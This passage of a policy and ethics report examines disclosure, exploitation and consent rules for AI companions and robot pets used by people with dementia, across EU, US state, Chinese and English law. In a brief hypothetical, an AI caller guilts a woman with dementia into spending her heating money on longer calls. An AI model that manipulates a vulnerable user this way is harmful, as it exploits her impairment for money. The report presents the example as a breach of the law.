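The Act exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional way from these duties, so a son who sets up a companion app for his mother does not have to explain it to her. The exemption also covers people who make deepfakes of people in their own household. It does not cover a paid carer who uses the app on behalf of an agency.

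The company that sells the app still has to inform the mother. It can easily fail to do so if the son completes the set-up, reads the notice and hands her the tablet, because the Commission counts the first interaction separately for each person. Software often can't detect that someone else has picked up the tablet, so the simplest solution is to give the notice at the start of every session.

A provider that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authority, so a daughter can complain for a mother who doesn't know anything is wrong.

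### Whose eyes decide what is obvious

A provider can omit the notice if a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. The test comes from consumer law, where courts ask what an average consumer would notice. A careless reading of this test would exempt many machines on a dementia ward, since any visitor can see that Pepper is a robot.

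The Commission asks providers to apply the test in two steps. The provider first works out who is likely to encounter the product, including people it did not intend as customers. It then considers how well-informed and observant an average member of that audience is, and assumes less knowledge and attention if the audience includes older or disabled people. For a robot sold to dementia units, the relevant person is therefore an average resident, not the nurse or a visiting relative.

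It is hard to describe someone who believes it is 1962 as reasonably circumspect. But the Commission also has a blunter rule that largely avoids this problem. A provider cannot rely on the exception if its system is open to the general public, including people with cognitive disabilities for whom the system's nature is less obvious. The Commission wants to limit the exception to cases that leave almost no doubt, and it specifically excludes AI-powered robotic pets that closely resemble real animals.

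Visible mechanical parts make it more obvious that a robot is a machine, so the maker of a hard plastic robot has a better argument for leaving out the notice than the maker of a furry one. The argument is still weak in dementia care, where one woman mothered Sanne, a hard-shelled robot. Companies that sell to dementia units should assume that they need the notice.

### Informing people and making them understand

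Article 50(1) requires only that people be informed, but the Commission asks for more when a provider can reasonably foresee that older or disabled people will use its system. The provider should then adapt the information to ensure their "full understanding". This applies even to products for the general public, because the public includes such people, so it covers general-purpose chatbots as well as telephones designed for people with dementia.

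"Full understanding" probably means that the provider has to design a notice that people in the group can generally understand, without testing every one of them. Requiring every user to understand the notice would make it unlawful to give an AI-powered robot seal to some people with severe dementia, who will not understand any notice, and the Commission does not draw that conclusion. It also says that disclosures should be feasible and proportionate. Even so, a company that has never tried its notice on anyone with dementia will struggle to show that it adapted the notice for them.

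Several common kinds of notice are not enough on their own, including a sentence in the terms and conditions and a digital watermark that only software can read. The notice "This system uses LLMs" is also insufficient because it names a technology without explaining what the person is dealing with. Distinctive tones can help people recognise an AI on the telephone, but they cannot replace a spoken statement.

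The Commission also rejects vague references to an "assistant", though its own example of a spoken notice is "This is an AI-powered assistant". Most people would understand that notice, but it would not help the man who thinks an AI assistant is someone who works in an office. "You are talking to a computer, not a person" is probably better for him, and the law allows the provider to use it.

Robot pets make the notice hard to deliver. The Commission's examples are mostly labels, greetings and spoken announcements, and a robot seal that doesn't speak can't give a greeting or an announcement. Information that appears only in the manual is insufficient. A large-print tag on the collar would be easy to notice, but many residents with moderate dementia could not make use of it. A company could include a card with a sentence for staff to say when they hand over the robot, but it cannot make them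 say it.

### When the notice is due

The person must get the information by the first interaction at the latest. The Commission says one prominent notice before someone first uses a system will usually be enough, but elsewhere says the notice should come at least once at the start of a session. This makes little difference for most people, but it determines whether Thursday's call should begin with a reminder for the woman who agreed to the telephone calls on Monday and had forgotten by Thursday.

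The Commission considers periodic reminders likely to be necessary in riskier situations, such as when users are older or disabled, or when they may become attached to an AI companion. Both apply to her, so she would probably need reminders. The Commission sets no interval, and it warns that people may stop noticing a message they see too often.

Providers must also ensure that the system says it is an AI when a person asks what it is, or when the conversation suggests that the person is confused about this. If the woman invites the caller for Christmas, the caller should tell her that it is an AI. For people who forget, this part of the guidance works better than reminders at any fixed interval, because it responds to the mistake. But the software has to recognise the mistake, which is much easier with an invitation to Christmas than with a fond remark about a granddaughter's age.

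The Commission makes no exception here for people upset by the correction. Much dementia-care advice lets a nurse depart from the truth when it would upset someone, but an AI provider has no clear permission to do so. The requirement is narrower than reality orientation, however. The machine must be honest about what it is, but Article 50(1) does not require it to tell Sandra that her mother is dead.

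### The ban on exploiting age or disability

A product that gives the notice can still be unlawful in other respects. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, if this materially distorts their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the company did not intend the distortion.

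Suppose an AI caller tells a woman with dementia that it will be lonely unless she pays for longer calls, and she spends her heating money on them. This looks like a clear breach of Article 5, even if every call began with a perfect disclosure that the caller was an AI. But if a resident's disability leads her to happily mistake an AI-powered dog for a real one, and she comes to no significant harm, Article 5 doesn't apply.

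The Irish resident who risked a fall to fetch milk for her robot cat is harder to classify. A broken hip would be significant harm, but it would be difficult to show that the robot's meow exploits her dementia, at least until the company learns of such accidents and keeps the meow. The robot would also have to qualify as an AI system.

*Precise Regulation in the Field of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services* (Dong and Wang, 2026) reports that Vietnam's AI law similarly forbids using AI to exploit the weaknesses of vulnerable groups in ways that cause harm, and that these groups expressly include people without legal capacity.

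### American states

In the United States, the rules on companion chatbots come mostly from the states. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists eleven states that had passed chatbot laws by June 2026. The laws are similar but differ on who gets a reminder.

New York's law has been in force since 5 November 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). It requires operators of AI companions to notify users at the start of an interaction and every three hours while it continues. Operators need to give the opening notice only once a day, so a person who forgets the morning's notice may not get another in the afternoon.

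California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a clear notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking that the chatbot is human. Oregon's SB 1546, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly the same test. The European Commission instead considers what an average member of the likely audience would think. Under either state law, if a reasonable person would recognise the voice as synthetic, the operator does not have to notify a resident who thinks it is a young woman's.

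Washington's HB 2225 avoids this problem by requiring operators, from 1 January 2027, to disclose that a chatbot is an AI at the start of an interaction and every three hours, regardless of what a reasonable person would think. According to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026), operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human or otherwise contradicting the disclosure. This could matter a good deal to someone with dementia, since a companion chatbot that opens with "I am an AI" and later talks about its weekend contradicts its own notice.

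Maine, which is not among the eleven states, has a more general law from 2025. A business that uses a chatbot in trade must tell consumers that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable consumer might otherwise be misled. The law sets no schedule for reminders.

The extra reminders in these laws are for children. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), Connecticut and Washington require reminders every three hours for adults and every hour for minors, while California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require the three-hour reminder only for minors. Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island require the three-hour reminder for everyone. Washington therefore requires reminders three times as often for a healthy 15-year-old as for an 88-year-old woman with moderate dementia.

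A practical reason for this is that estimating whether someone is under 18 is easier and less intrusive than assessing their memory. Giving everyone the same notice also spares people with dementia from having to reveal a diagnosis. But these reasons support giving all adults frequent notices rather than excluding them.

A three-hour interval is also almost irrelevant to some products that older people use. Talking Buddy's calls last only minutes, so under a law like New York's only the opening notice would matter. Gluck points out that California's law doesn't define how long a pause must be before an interaction stops being continuous. Someone who talks to a companion all day, ten minutes at a time, might never get a reminder.

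The definitions leave out other products. California and Washington cover only systems with a natural-language interface, which excludes robot pets that don't understand speech. Oregon exempts stand-alone voice assistants and software that operates solely to assist or support the care of patients or residents in a facility. The care exemption seems sensible for software that schedules medication, but a company could argue that companionship is part of care. If that argument succeeds, a companion chatbot in a dementia unit would not need the disclosure it would need in a healthy person's home.

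### China

China's *Interim Measures* apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and four other government bodies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. City-Yuwa's translation (2026) gives the full text in Japanese.

Providers must tell users that they are dealing with an AI and not a person. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the provider must remind them of this with a pop-up or something equally prominent. After every two hours of continuous use, providers must also remind users how long they have been using the service, but this reminder need not mention AI. The full text of the rules applies the two-hour reminder to everyone, although Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction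 Services* (2026) links it to signs of dependence.

Article 15 requires providers to guide older users in healthy use of the service, display safety risks prominently, and respond promptly to their questions and requests for help. Other articles require providers to ask users for a guardian or emergency contact where necessary, and to alert that person if the user's life is in danger or the user is suffering a serious financial loss. Alerting a relative may well do more than another notice to help someone with dementia who is about to send her savings to a companion app.

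The draft measures in the Cyberspace Administration of China's consultation notice (2025) would have prohibited services that simulate an older user's relatives or other people with a specific relationship to them. The final text bans virtual relatives only for minors, so nothing in it specifically forbids a company from offering an 85-year-old a simulated son. Its more general bans still apply, including those on manipulating users into unreasonable decisions and on encouraging emotional dependence that damages their real relationships.

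The final text also omits a pop-up that the draft required at first use and at every new login. People who forget therefore lose a reminder that would have reached them whether or not anyone had noticed a problem. The remaining pop-up appears only if the provider detects excessive dependence. A woman who talks to an AI companion for five minutes a day and believes it is her niece may show no sign of dependence.

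Dong and Wang mainly criticise the measures for identifying vulnerable users only by age. A woman of 85 with an excellent memory gets the protections for older people, but a man of 50 who has had a severe stroke does not. They propose also treating people with intellectual disabilities or mental health problems as vulnerable, and assessing users before they start using the most immersive features. The assessment would draw on questionnaires, behaviour and any medical evidence that the user or a guardian chooses to provide. Providers would repeat it because a person's mental state can change.

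The proposal addresses a gap, but it would give companion companies sensitive information about who is easiest to mislead. Dong and Wang would forbid companies to use the results for commercial profiling or pricing, and would let users ask for a human review. Those safeguards are necessary, but a regulator would have to check that companies follow them. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a breach endangers someone's life or health and causes harm.

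The table compares the rules on notices. For the EU, it follows the Commission's reading of the law.

| Law | Who must get the notice | When | How often after that | Whether understanding counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | Anyone interacting directly with an AI system, unless its nature is obvious | By the first interaction, and when the person asks or seems confused | No fixed interval, but reminders are likely to be necessary for vulnerable people and AI companions | Yes, in designing the notice, but with no test of each person |
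| New York | Users of AI companions | At the start, at most once a day | Every three hours | No separate requirement |
| California | Users, if a reasonable person would be misled | No set time | Every three hours, for known minors only | No separate requirement |
| Oregon, from January 2027 | Users, if a reasonable person would think it human | No set time | Every three hours, for minors only | No separate requirement |
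| Washington, from January 2027 | All users of companion chatbots | At the start | Every three hours, or every hour for minors | No separate requirement |
| Maine | Consumers, if a reasonable consumer might be misled | No set time | No reminders | No separate requirement |
| China | Users of services offering continuing emotional interaction | No set time | When the user shows signs of excessive dependence | No separate requirement |

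### Principles without legal force

Some older guidance addresses deception more directly than these laws do. In 2010 a group convened by two British research funders, including the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), drew up five principles of robotics. One is that designers should not make robots deceptive to exploit vulnerable users, and that it should be clear a robot is a machine.

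The group accepted that robot pets could comfort people who cannot look after an animal, but it worried that a manufacturer might claim a robot had needs to get money out of an owner who had grown attached to it. The principle doesn't depend on a definition of AI, so it covers the simplest robot cat as well as the most advanced chatbot, but a manufacturer cannot be fined for ignoring it.

In a broader statement in 2014, the Swedish Medical Ethics Council said that nobody should lead patients to believe that a robot has capabilities it lacks (Iversen, Persson and Redmalm, 2024, *Playful framings of social robots in dementia care*). One way to prevent such misunderstandings is to give everyone involved complete information about what the robot can do. The statement concerns what patients believe, so it would apply to staff who say that a robot seal likes someone, even if they have already explained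 that it is a machine.

Iversen and colleagues doubt that full information should always come first in dementia care. They filmed 211 minutes of interaction with robot animals in two Swedish care homes and analysed 20 moments when staff and residents reached a shared understanding of what they were doing, 18 of which involved play. The researchers think the robots' ambiguity made this possible, because people could joke about a robot cat without first deciding what it was. A carer who keeps supplying facts may end up teaching residents instead of joking with them.

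This is a fair warning against lecturing people, and it fits Petra's reaction to the question about batteries. But the recordings do not show that a short explanation beforehand would have prevented the play. Staff suggested which situations to film and may have chosen ones that tended to go well. Iversen and colleagues acknowledge that some residents resisted the play and had a right not to take part.

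A carer can follow much of the Swedish statement by explaining the robot cat when she brings it in, so that she doesn't have to interrupt residents while they play with it. If a resident then scolds the cat for its manners, she can laugh along with him.

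## Obtaining consent from a person who will forget it

A carer who brings in a robot cat and explains what it is has informed the resident, but she hasn't asked whether the resident wants it. Most people's answer stands until they change their mind. A resident with dementia may have forgotten both the explanation and the answer by teatime, so staff need to know whether the answer was valid and how long they can rely on it.

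### How the law tests capacity

Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity for a decision if she can't understand the relevant information, can't retain it, can't use or weigh it, or can't communicate her choice by any means. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* call this a "functional" test because it looks at how the person decides. A diagnosis of dementia is therefore not enough to show incapacity. Community Care Inform's *Case law and the process of assessing mental capacity* points out that a foolish choice isn't enough either. Age UK's *One minute guide to the Mental Capacity Act 2005* adds that people must have all practicable help before anyone treats them as unable to decide.

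Section 3(3) largely keeps people with Alzheimer's disease from failing the retention requirement, because retaining the information "for a short period only" does not prevent a person from being able to make the decision. A resident who keeps an explanation of some AI telephone calls in mind for ten minutes, thinks about it and says yes has made a valid decision, even if she can't recall it at lunch. Ireland has the same rule in its *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015*, which also provides that someone who lacks capacity for a matter at one time may have it at another.

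Without this rule, a person with severe memory loss could decide almost nothing for herself. But it works best for decisions that staff carry out straight away. A haircut is over before the resident forgets agreeing to it, whereas an AI companion may ring every day for months. She can still refuse to pick up the telephone, but she can't withdraw her permission for recordings if she doesn't know that she gave it. In a 2012 case, Mr Justice Hedley drew a related distinction between a single act, such as making a will, and the continuous management of one's affairs. Using an AI companion has elements of both. The resident's agreement is a good reason to start the calls, but it only weakly supports continuing them for a year without asking her again.

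American assessors often use four abilities that the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso set out in 1988: communicating a choice, understanding the relevant information, appreciating one's own situation and its consequences, and reasoning about the options. Retention is not a separate item, but appreciation matters a good deal here. A woman might explain correctly that AI callers are computer programs, then add that her own caller is a young woman from Leeds. She understands the general fact but doesn't apply it to herself. An English assessor would probably treat this as a failure to understand or weigh the information.

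### What the person has to grasp

Under section 3(4), the relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or of not deciding. The Act does not list the relevant information for AI companions. Its code of practice doesn't help either, because it dates from 2007 and, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated*, has never been updated.

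A sensible list of what a person needs to know to consent to a telephone companion would be short. She needs to know that she is talking to a computer, not a human being, and who can listen to or read what she says. She also needs to know that the companion makes mistakes and can't visit or send her things, what it costs, that she can stop, and what she could have instead. She doesn't need to know what a language model is. The list for a simple robot cat that records nothing would be shorter: it is a machine, it doesn't need food, and she can send it away.

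A carer explaining the calls can easily leave out that she will probably forget the explanation and may come to think the caller is a person. The carer can tell her this while she understands it: "You might forget I told you, and think it's a real girl. Would you mind?" If she says she would hate that, staff have a strong reason to choose a plainer voice or not to start the calls.

Asking the person about consequences tests her understanding better than having her repeat a phrase. If the carer asks, "Suppose you fell over and told it, what would happen?" and she answers that the girl would come and pick her up, she hasn't understood what the device is.

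People who buy a device for home use may never have a conversation about consent. *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology* points out that when companies sell assistive devices directly to consumers, consent is reduced to accepting terms of service that people rarely read. If a son taps "I accept" on his mother's tablet, she has not agreed to anything.

### When capacity is absent or comes and goes

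When a person's capacity to consent is in doubt, the first response is to give her more help with the decision. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and it obliges states to give them the support they need to use it. *Assistive technologies for people with dementia* describes this as a move from substituted decision-making, in which somebody else decides, to supported decision-making. The UN committee that monitors the convention goes further than English law. It wants states to abolish substituted decisions altogether and, where a person's wishes remain unclear, to rely on the best interpretation of her will and preferences.

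Support can include a demonstration and a trial. In a Hong Kong study of home gardening therapy, *Effectiveness of a Dyadic Technology–Enhanced Home-Based Horticultural Therapy on Psychosocial Well-Being*, a research assistant demonstrated the equipment and let people with dementia try some of the activities. Only those who still wanted to take part could then sign the consent form. The same approach suits an AI companion, because hearing a computer talk for two minutes conveys more than a description of it. The danger is that a supporter may answer for the person, for example by saying, "Mum loves it, don't you, Mum?"

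If she still can't decide, someone else must decide in her best interests. In England and Wales that means considering her past and present wishes, her values, the views of those close to her, and whether something less restrictive would work. An attorney or court-appointed deputy makes the decision if they have authority over it. Otherwise it usually falls to whoever proposes to provide the device, such as the care home. A son without that authority can't consent for his mother, though staff should normally consult him.

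Even when someone else makes the decision, the person's own reaction still matters. The Swedish study *Behaviour-directed interventions for problematic person transfer situations in two dementia care dyads* quotes a definition of assent as an affirmative agreement in words or "a nonverbal indication of willingness to cooperate". The researchers were filming how carers helped people with dementia to move. They asked for assent close to each recording and gave the person time to respond. They would not include anyone whose wishes were uncertain or who seemed displeased. Dissent can also be nonverbal. A resident who turns her face away from a robot seal each time it appears is probably refusing it.

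In 2007 the British nursing researcher Jan Dewing set out a method based on such signs, called process consent. The researcher first learns from people who know the participant how she usually shows contentment and unease, and works out what the participant can decide for herself. The researcher then seeks her initial consent, checks it throughout, and afterwards tells staff about anything they need to follow up. Dewing designed the method for research, but a care home can use it to seek consent for a device such as a robot. It suits someone who forgets because it never relies on one remembered agreement. However, it depends on the skill and honesty of the observer, who may want the device to succeed.

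English law has recently given more weight to signs of contentment. On 2 June 2026 the UK Supreme Court ruled that a person who lacks capacity to decide where she lives can still consent to what would otherwise be a deprivation of liberty. She needs only to be aware of her surroundings, have a basic understanding of her living circumstances and show that she accepts them (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026, *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*). If she understands where she is and has a realistic chance to object but doesn't, her silence can count as tacit consent. Her compliance may carry less weight if she is sedated. Three charities that intervened in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation" (Local Government Lawyer, *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*).

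The ruling concerns confinement, so it doesn't lower the test for agreeing to an AI companion. Its reasoning also wouldn't apply well to one. A resident can show whether a locked front door bothers her because she experiences it, but she doesn't experience a company storing her conversations. If she is content during a call, staff can infer that she likes the call, but not whether she accepts the storage.

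### How researchers have obtained consent

Researchers studying social robots have mostly relied on relatives for consent once dementia is moderate or severe. In *Use of a Social Robot (LOVOT) for Persons With Dementia*, a study in three Danish nursing homes, a few residents signed for themselves, but a spouse, daughter or son signed for most. The project did not need approval from the regional ethics committee because LOVOT was not a medical device and the study tested no new treatment. In *Effects of the Level of Interactivity of a Social Robot*, a study of a robotic sheep in the Netherlands, the researchers held a meeting for residents' legal representatives, which covered the residents' right to refuse at any time. They obtained consent for 24 of the 26 residents they approached.

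Some studies sought both a relative's consent and the person's own agreement. In the Japanese study *Positive Emotional Responses to Socially Assistive Robots in People With Dementia*, participants with at most mild dementia consented for themselves. For those with moderate or severe dementia, the researchers obtained the family's consent, then explained the procedure to the participant in plain language and asked for approval. This is better than a relative's signature alone, but it sorts people by stage of dementia instead of testing whether each person can make the decision. Someone with moderate dementia may be able to decide whether to spend ten minutes with a robot.

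Other researchers sought agreement mainly from the person with dementia. In *Use of dementia care technologies to increase engagement*, a 2026 study on a specialist hospital ward, the researchers considered written consent too burdensome for patients. Instead, an allied health assistant asked for verbal assent and watched patients' faces and body language, while posters informed families. The researchers recorded no names. In *Cultural Feasibility of Conversational Robots for Dementia Care in India*, all participants, including 11 people with dementia, gave written consent after researchers told them about the video recording and where the data would be stored.

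*Distributed agency in HRI* describes a Danish-led study in a home for people with severe dementia. Legal guardians consented, and the researchers deliberately did not ask the residents, because having to decide can overwhelm them. Close contact with the robot happened only if a resident started it, so residents could refuse by staying away. They could not learn from this arrangement that a person was operating the robot by remote control.

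Some studies avoid the problem by leaving people out. *Let's make up a story*, a study of a storytelling robot, chose participants partly by their willingness and excluded people with severe dementia because they had limited ability to interact with the robot. This is reasonable for one study, but if many do the same, care homes will know least about the residents who are least able to consent.

A relative who signs a study form usually consents to the resident taking part and being filmed. The signature doesn't show whether the relative also accepted that the resident might think the robot was alive. A care home can therefore use these researchers' methods of reading assent, but it can't treat their consent forms as a precedent for deception.

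### Whether a proxy can agree to the deception

Suppose a son has authority to decide for his mother, who lacks capacity for this decision, and he agrees that she may have AI telephone calls. A month later she believes the caller is a young woman, and a care worker tells her that the young woman is on holiday this week. The son agreed to the calls, but it is much less clear that he agreed to let care workers reinforce his mother's mistaken belief about the caller.

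The case for letting a proxy consent to the device but not to deception about it starts from the patient's ability to object. Proxies can authorise many things that would otherwise wrong a patient, including surgery. But a patient who can't consent to an injection can still pull her arm away. This ability to assent or dissent is her remaining protection, and it doesn't work against deception. If staff deceive her about who is calling, she can refuse to come to the telephone, but, like the resident at the fake bus stop, she can't object to a pretence she doesn't know about.

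MacKenzie (2021) gives a strong counterargument in *Caring by Lying*. People who care for one another often have each other's hypothetical consent to a deception, meaning good reason to think the other person would have agreed if asked. For example, MacKenzie's partner hides from her that the furnace has broken while she is trying to meet a writing deadline, as she would want him to. Relatives can rely on such consent because they know the person's values, and because acting for each other without asking is a normal part of close relationships. A stranger with the same knowledge would lack the standing to use it. MacKenzie adds that a mother who loves her son has an interest in his not collapsing from exhaustion, so she can sometimes have reason to accept a lie that spares him.

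On this account, professional carers can presume hypothetical consent only for a narrow range of deceptions. MacKenzie concludes that they should tell the family what deception they are using and ask for the family's consent. A company that sells companion calls has even less basis for presuming consent, since it has no close relationship with the woman and profits from her attachment.

The philosopher Sissela Bok objected that it is often unclear whether the person would have agreed. MacKenzie replies that a good reason to believe so is enough, even if the belief turns out to be false. However, there is some evidence that most people would not want to be left believing that a machine is human. Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, asked 825 American adults to imagine that they had dementia and that their main supporter let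 them believe an artificial companion was a real human. Of those who answered, 44% said they would be very uncomfortable, 26% somewhat uncomfortable and 9% very comfortable. Among people aged 65 and over, 49% chose "very uncomfortable", compared with 36% of younger respondents. Those who reported memory problems answered much like everyone else.

The respondents belonged to an online research panel and were mostly white, well educated and confident with computers. None had dementia, and several said they couldn't predict how they would feel. They were asked about a talking machine, so their answers may not apply to a robot cat. Still, a son who knows nothing specific about his mother's wishes has better reason to expect her to refuse this deception than to accept it.

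Relatives may be more lenient than the people they decide for. In *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people*, only 20 of 67 younger adults raised any ethical concern about companion robots when asked an open question. Participants often raised a concern and then excused it if the robot soothed or stimulated their relative. The comparison is rough because the two surveys asked different questions, but it suggests that staff should ask relatives what the person would have said, and how they know, before asking what they think themselves.

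Matilda Carter's *Ethical Deception?* argues that respect for people with dementia can itself require withholding the truth and, in limited circumstances, lying. If so, a kind but untrue answer to a frightened person would not need a proxy's consent. But the argument is about responding to people who already have a false belief, so it gives little support to creating a new one by giving them an AI that they will mistake for a human.

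A proxy's agreement to a device should cover only the device. The proxy may also agree to a specific departure from honesty, such as not correcting his mother when she speaks fondly of "the girl who rings", if staff describe it to him and he has evidence that she would accept it. He shouldn't agree to deception in general, and he can't release the provider from its legal duty to disclose that the caller is an AI.

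In *A Tangled Web* (2021), Dresser accepts that benevolent deception can be justified but urges caution, arguing that there are often more respectful and less risky ways to help. The physician Jason Karlawish replied in *Creating the Truth with Persons Living with Advanced Dementia* (2021) that it would be misguided and cruel to ban deception, as homes ban restraints, or to insist always on the truth. He prefers "creative care", which treats people with dementia as capable of imagination and invites carers to join them in it. This approach has some appeal when a resident makes up stories about a robot cat. It is harder to apply to a telephone call, where the resident may not know that anyone is making anything up.

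### Agreeing in advance to be misled

A person could decide this while she is well instead of leaving it to a proxy. Suppose a woman with very early Alzheimer's disease writes, "If I end up thinking the computer is a friend, and it makes me happy, leave me be." Another writes, "I never want a machine to fool me." Five years later, both chat cheerfully with an AI caller they take for a young woman.

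The philosopher Ronald Dworkin would give both notes great weight. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a good meal, from critical interests, which concern the shape and meaning of a whole life. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* explains his argument that someone who has lost capacity still has the critical interests she formed earlier but no longer has a clear sense of them, so others should judge them as she did when she was competent. On this view, the second woman's cheerful calls damage something she cared about, even though she no longer knows it.

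Dworkin's best-known example is Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy. He imagined that she had earlier signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness, and argued for following it. Dresser disagrees. *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences* summarises her view that carers should assess the patient's present interests, because concerns such as dignity and privacy may no longer affect a severely impaired person's well-being. Enforcing the patient's earlier preferences could seriously harm her. For Dresser, the second woman's pleasure in her calls counts for more than a sentence she no longer remembers or cares about.

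One defence of Dresser, that the woman with dementia is a different person from the one who wrote the note, makes it hard to explain why the earlier woman's savings should pay for the later one's care. *Demented patients and the quandaries of identity* attributes a view of this kind to Dresser herself. *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* reports another argument that can be used against her, that dementia usually removes values without supplying new ones. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska gives a better reply to Dworkin by arguing that many people with dementia can still value things as well as enjoy them. A resident who becomes indignant on learning that her caller is a machine may be expressing a conviction about honesty, and her carers should take it as seriously as anything she wrote.

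The conflict is easier to reduce with AI callers than in Margo's case, where the choice was between treating her and letting her die. For the second woman, the home can keep the calls and give the caller an obviously mechanical voice. If she enjoys them just as much, her earlier wish is respected and she loses nothing. If she loses interest, her enjoyment probably depended on the mistake, and someone has to choose between Dworkin's view and Dresser's. The home should then usually follow her note, because she addressed this situation directly and the home can look for other company for her.

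The first woman's note permits the calls but does not require them, so if they begin to worry her, staff can stop without going against anything she asked for. They should also ask what she had in mind. If she pictured a chatty toy, she did not clearly agree to a fluent voice that remembers her grandchildren's names and reports to a company.

Jongsma and van de Vathorst (2015), in *Beyond competence*, defend a similar practice in research, where people with early dementia can authorise later studies in advance. They argue that this is compatible with protecting participants who have lost capacity. Such protection normally includes stopping if the person objects. The first woman can't object to a pretence she hasn't noticed, so an advance agreement to deception needs a substitute for this safeguard, such as a named person outside the company who reviews the agreement every few months and can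 end it.

In England and Wales, neither note would bind anyone, because a binding advance decision can only refuse medical treatment. A note about AI companions is instead evidence of the person's wishes in a best-interests decision. *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2022) tested Let's Talk Tech, a web application that helps people record such wishes early. A person with mild Alzheimer's disease and a care partner go through it together without a professional. It covers location tracking, home sensors, web cameras and artificial companion robots. For each, it explains the risks, benefits and alternatives, and records whether the person would want it and on what conditions. The pair can edit the summary of these choices later.

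Of the 33 pairs who enrolled, 29 finished, and more than 90% of participants thought the information was balanced. All but one of these pairs were couples, and each participant received $150, so families may find the tool harder to complete unprompted. The published results concern whether people could and would use the tool, but do not show that relatives follow the recorded wishes years later. People who use the tool could also say whether they would mind mistaking the companion for a person.

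### Confiding in the wrong listener

Privacy was the most common subject of the written comments in the survey by Berridge, Zhou and colleagues. A woman who mistakes an AI caller for a friend may tell it that her son has been taking money from her purse, or read out her bank card number because it kindly asks how her shopping went.

*Views and experiences on the use of voice assistants* describes voice assistants as always listening, so they may also pick up a roommate, a visitor or a nurse discussing somebody else's medication, even though only the resident consented.

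Asking her again before each call doesn't fully solve this, because she may understand at ten o'clock that a computer is listening and forget by five past. Collecting less is safer. A home can ask the supplier to keep no recordings, or to delete them within days, and not to use any for advertising or training other systems. The home should know the name or job title of anyone who can read a transcript. A pause button helps people who remember what it does, and a carer can press it for the others.

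Staff do need to know about some remarks, such as that she has fallen or that somebody is hurting her. The home should decide beforehand which kinds of remarks it will pass on to staff, and include them in the explanation: "If you tell it you're hurt, it will tell us." A general wish to monitor her is not a good enough reason to read the rest. Nor is the son's curiosity, particularly if she has been talking about him.

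### From first offer to withdrawal

In this invented example, Maureen is 83, has moderate Alzheimer's disease and lives in an English care home that wants to offer her a daily phone call from an AI. Her daughter Clare holds a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare, which lets Clare make this decision if Maureen lacks the capacity to make it herself.

| Step | What happens | What staff record |
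|---|---|---|
| Before the offer | The manager asks the supplier who can hear the calls, and asks Maureen and Clare how Maureen has felt about machines and privacy | Clare's legal authority; Maureen's views in her own words; who has access to the calls |
| Demonstration, 10 a.m. | A carer explains the caller with a picture card, then they try a two-minute call together on the loudspeaker | The words and card the carer used; the time; who was present |
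| Capacity test, straight afterwards | Maureen says it's a computer, the office can read what she says, and it couldn't pick her up if she fell. She wouldn't mind forgetting, "as long as nobody's laughing at me" | Her answers word for word; a finding on each part of the test; her agreement |
| First fortnight | Before each call, the carer says what it is and asks if she wants it. She declines twice | Each yes or no, including gestures; her mood afterwards |
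| Week three | Maureen tells the cook that the girl on the telephone is coming to tea. The team asks the supplier for a plainer voice | What she said and when; how the cook replied; the change of voice and its effect |
| Month four | After two morning attempts, Maureen can't say who is listening even just after an explanation. The team and Clare hold a best-interests meeting | Why she now lacks capacity for this decision; the options considered; exactly what Clare agreed to; a review date |
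| Month six | Maureen pushes the receiver away three days running and looks tearful. Staff stop the calls and check for pain, infection and hearing trouble | Dates and behaviour; the results of the checks; who stopped the calls |
| Withdrawal | The home ends the service, asks the supplier to delete her data, and arranges for a volunteer to visit | The end date; confirmation of deletion; whether she asks after the caller, and how staff respond |

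Maureen's remark about nobody laughing at her is the most useful entry in the file, because Clare can use it at the month-four meeting to judge what her mother would accept. Clare might agree that staff need not correct every fond remark about the girl, but refuse to let them make up news about her or tell the story for fun in the staff room.

The best-interests decision also needs to be narrower than Maureen's own consent. She knowingly accepted that the office could read her calls. Now that she can't understand this, the team should ask whether anyone needs to read them, and turn the transcripts off if nobody does.

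Clare may be reluctant to stop in month six, because the calls had cheered her mother up for a long time. *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia* notes that people with dementia often refuse medication, meals and showers. A refusal can reflect how the person feels at that moment, so once staff have ruled out illness, they can fairly offer the telephone again on another morning. If Maureen pushes it away again, they should leave it. Carers sometimes have to work round a refusal of insulin because going without it could kill the patient, but missing a conversation with an AI does no comparable harm.

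## Answering when the person asks "Are you real?"

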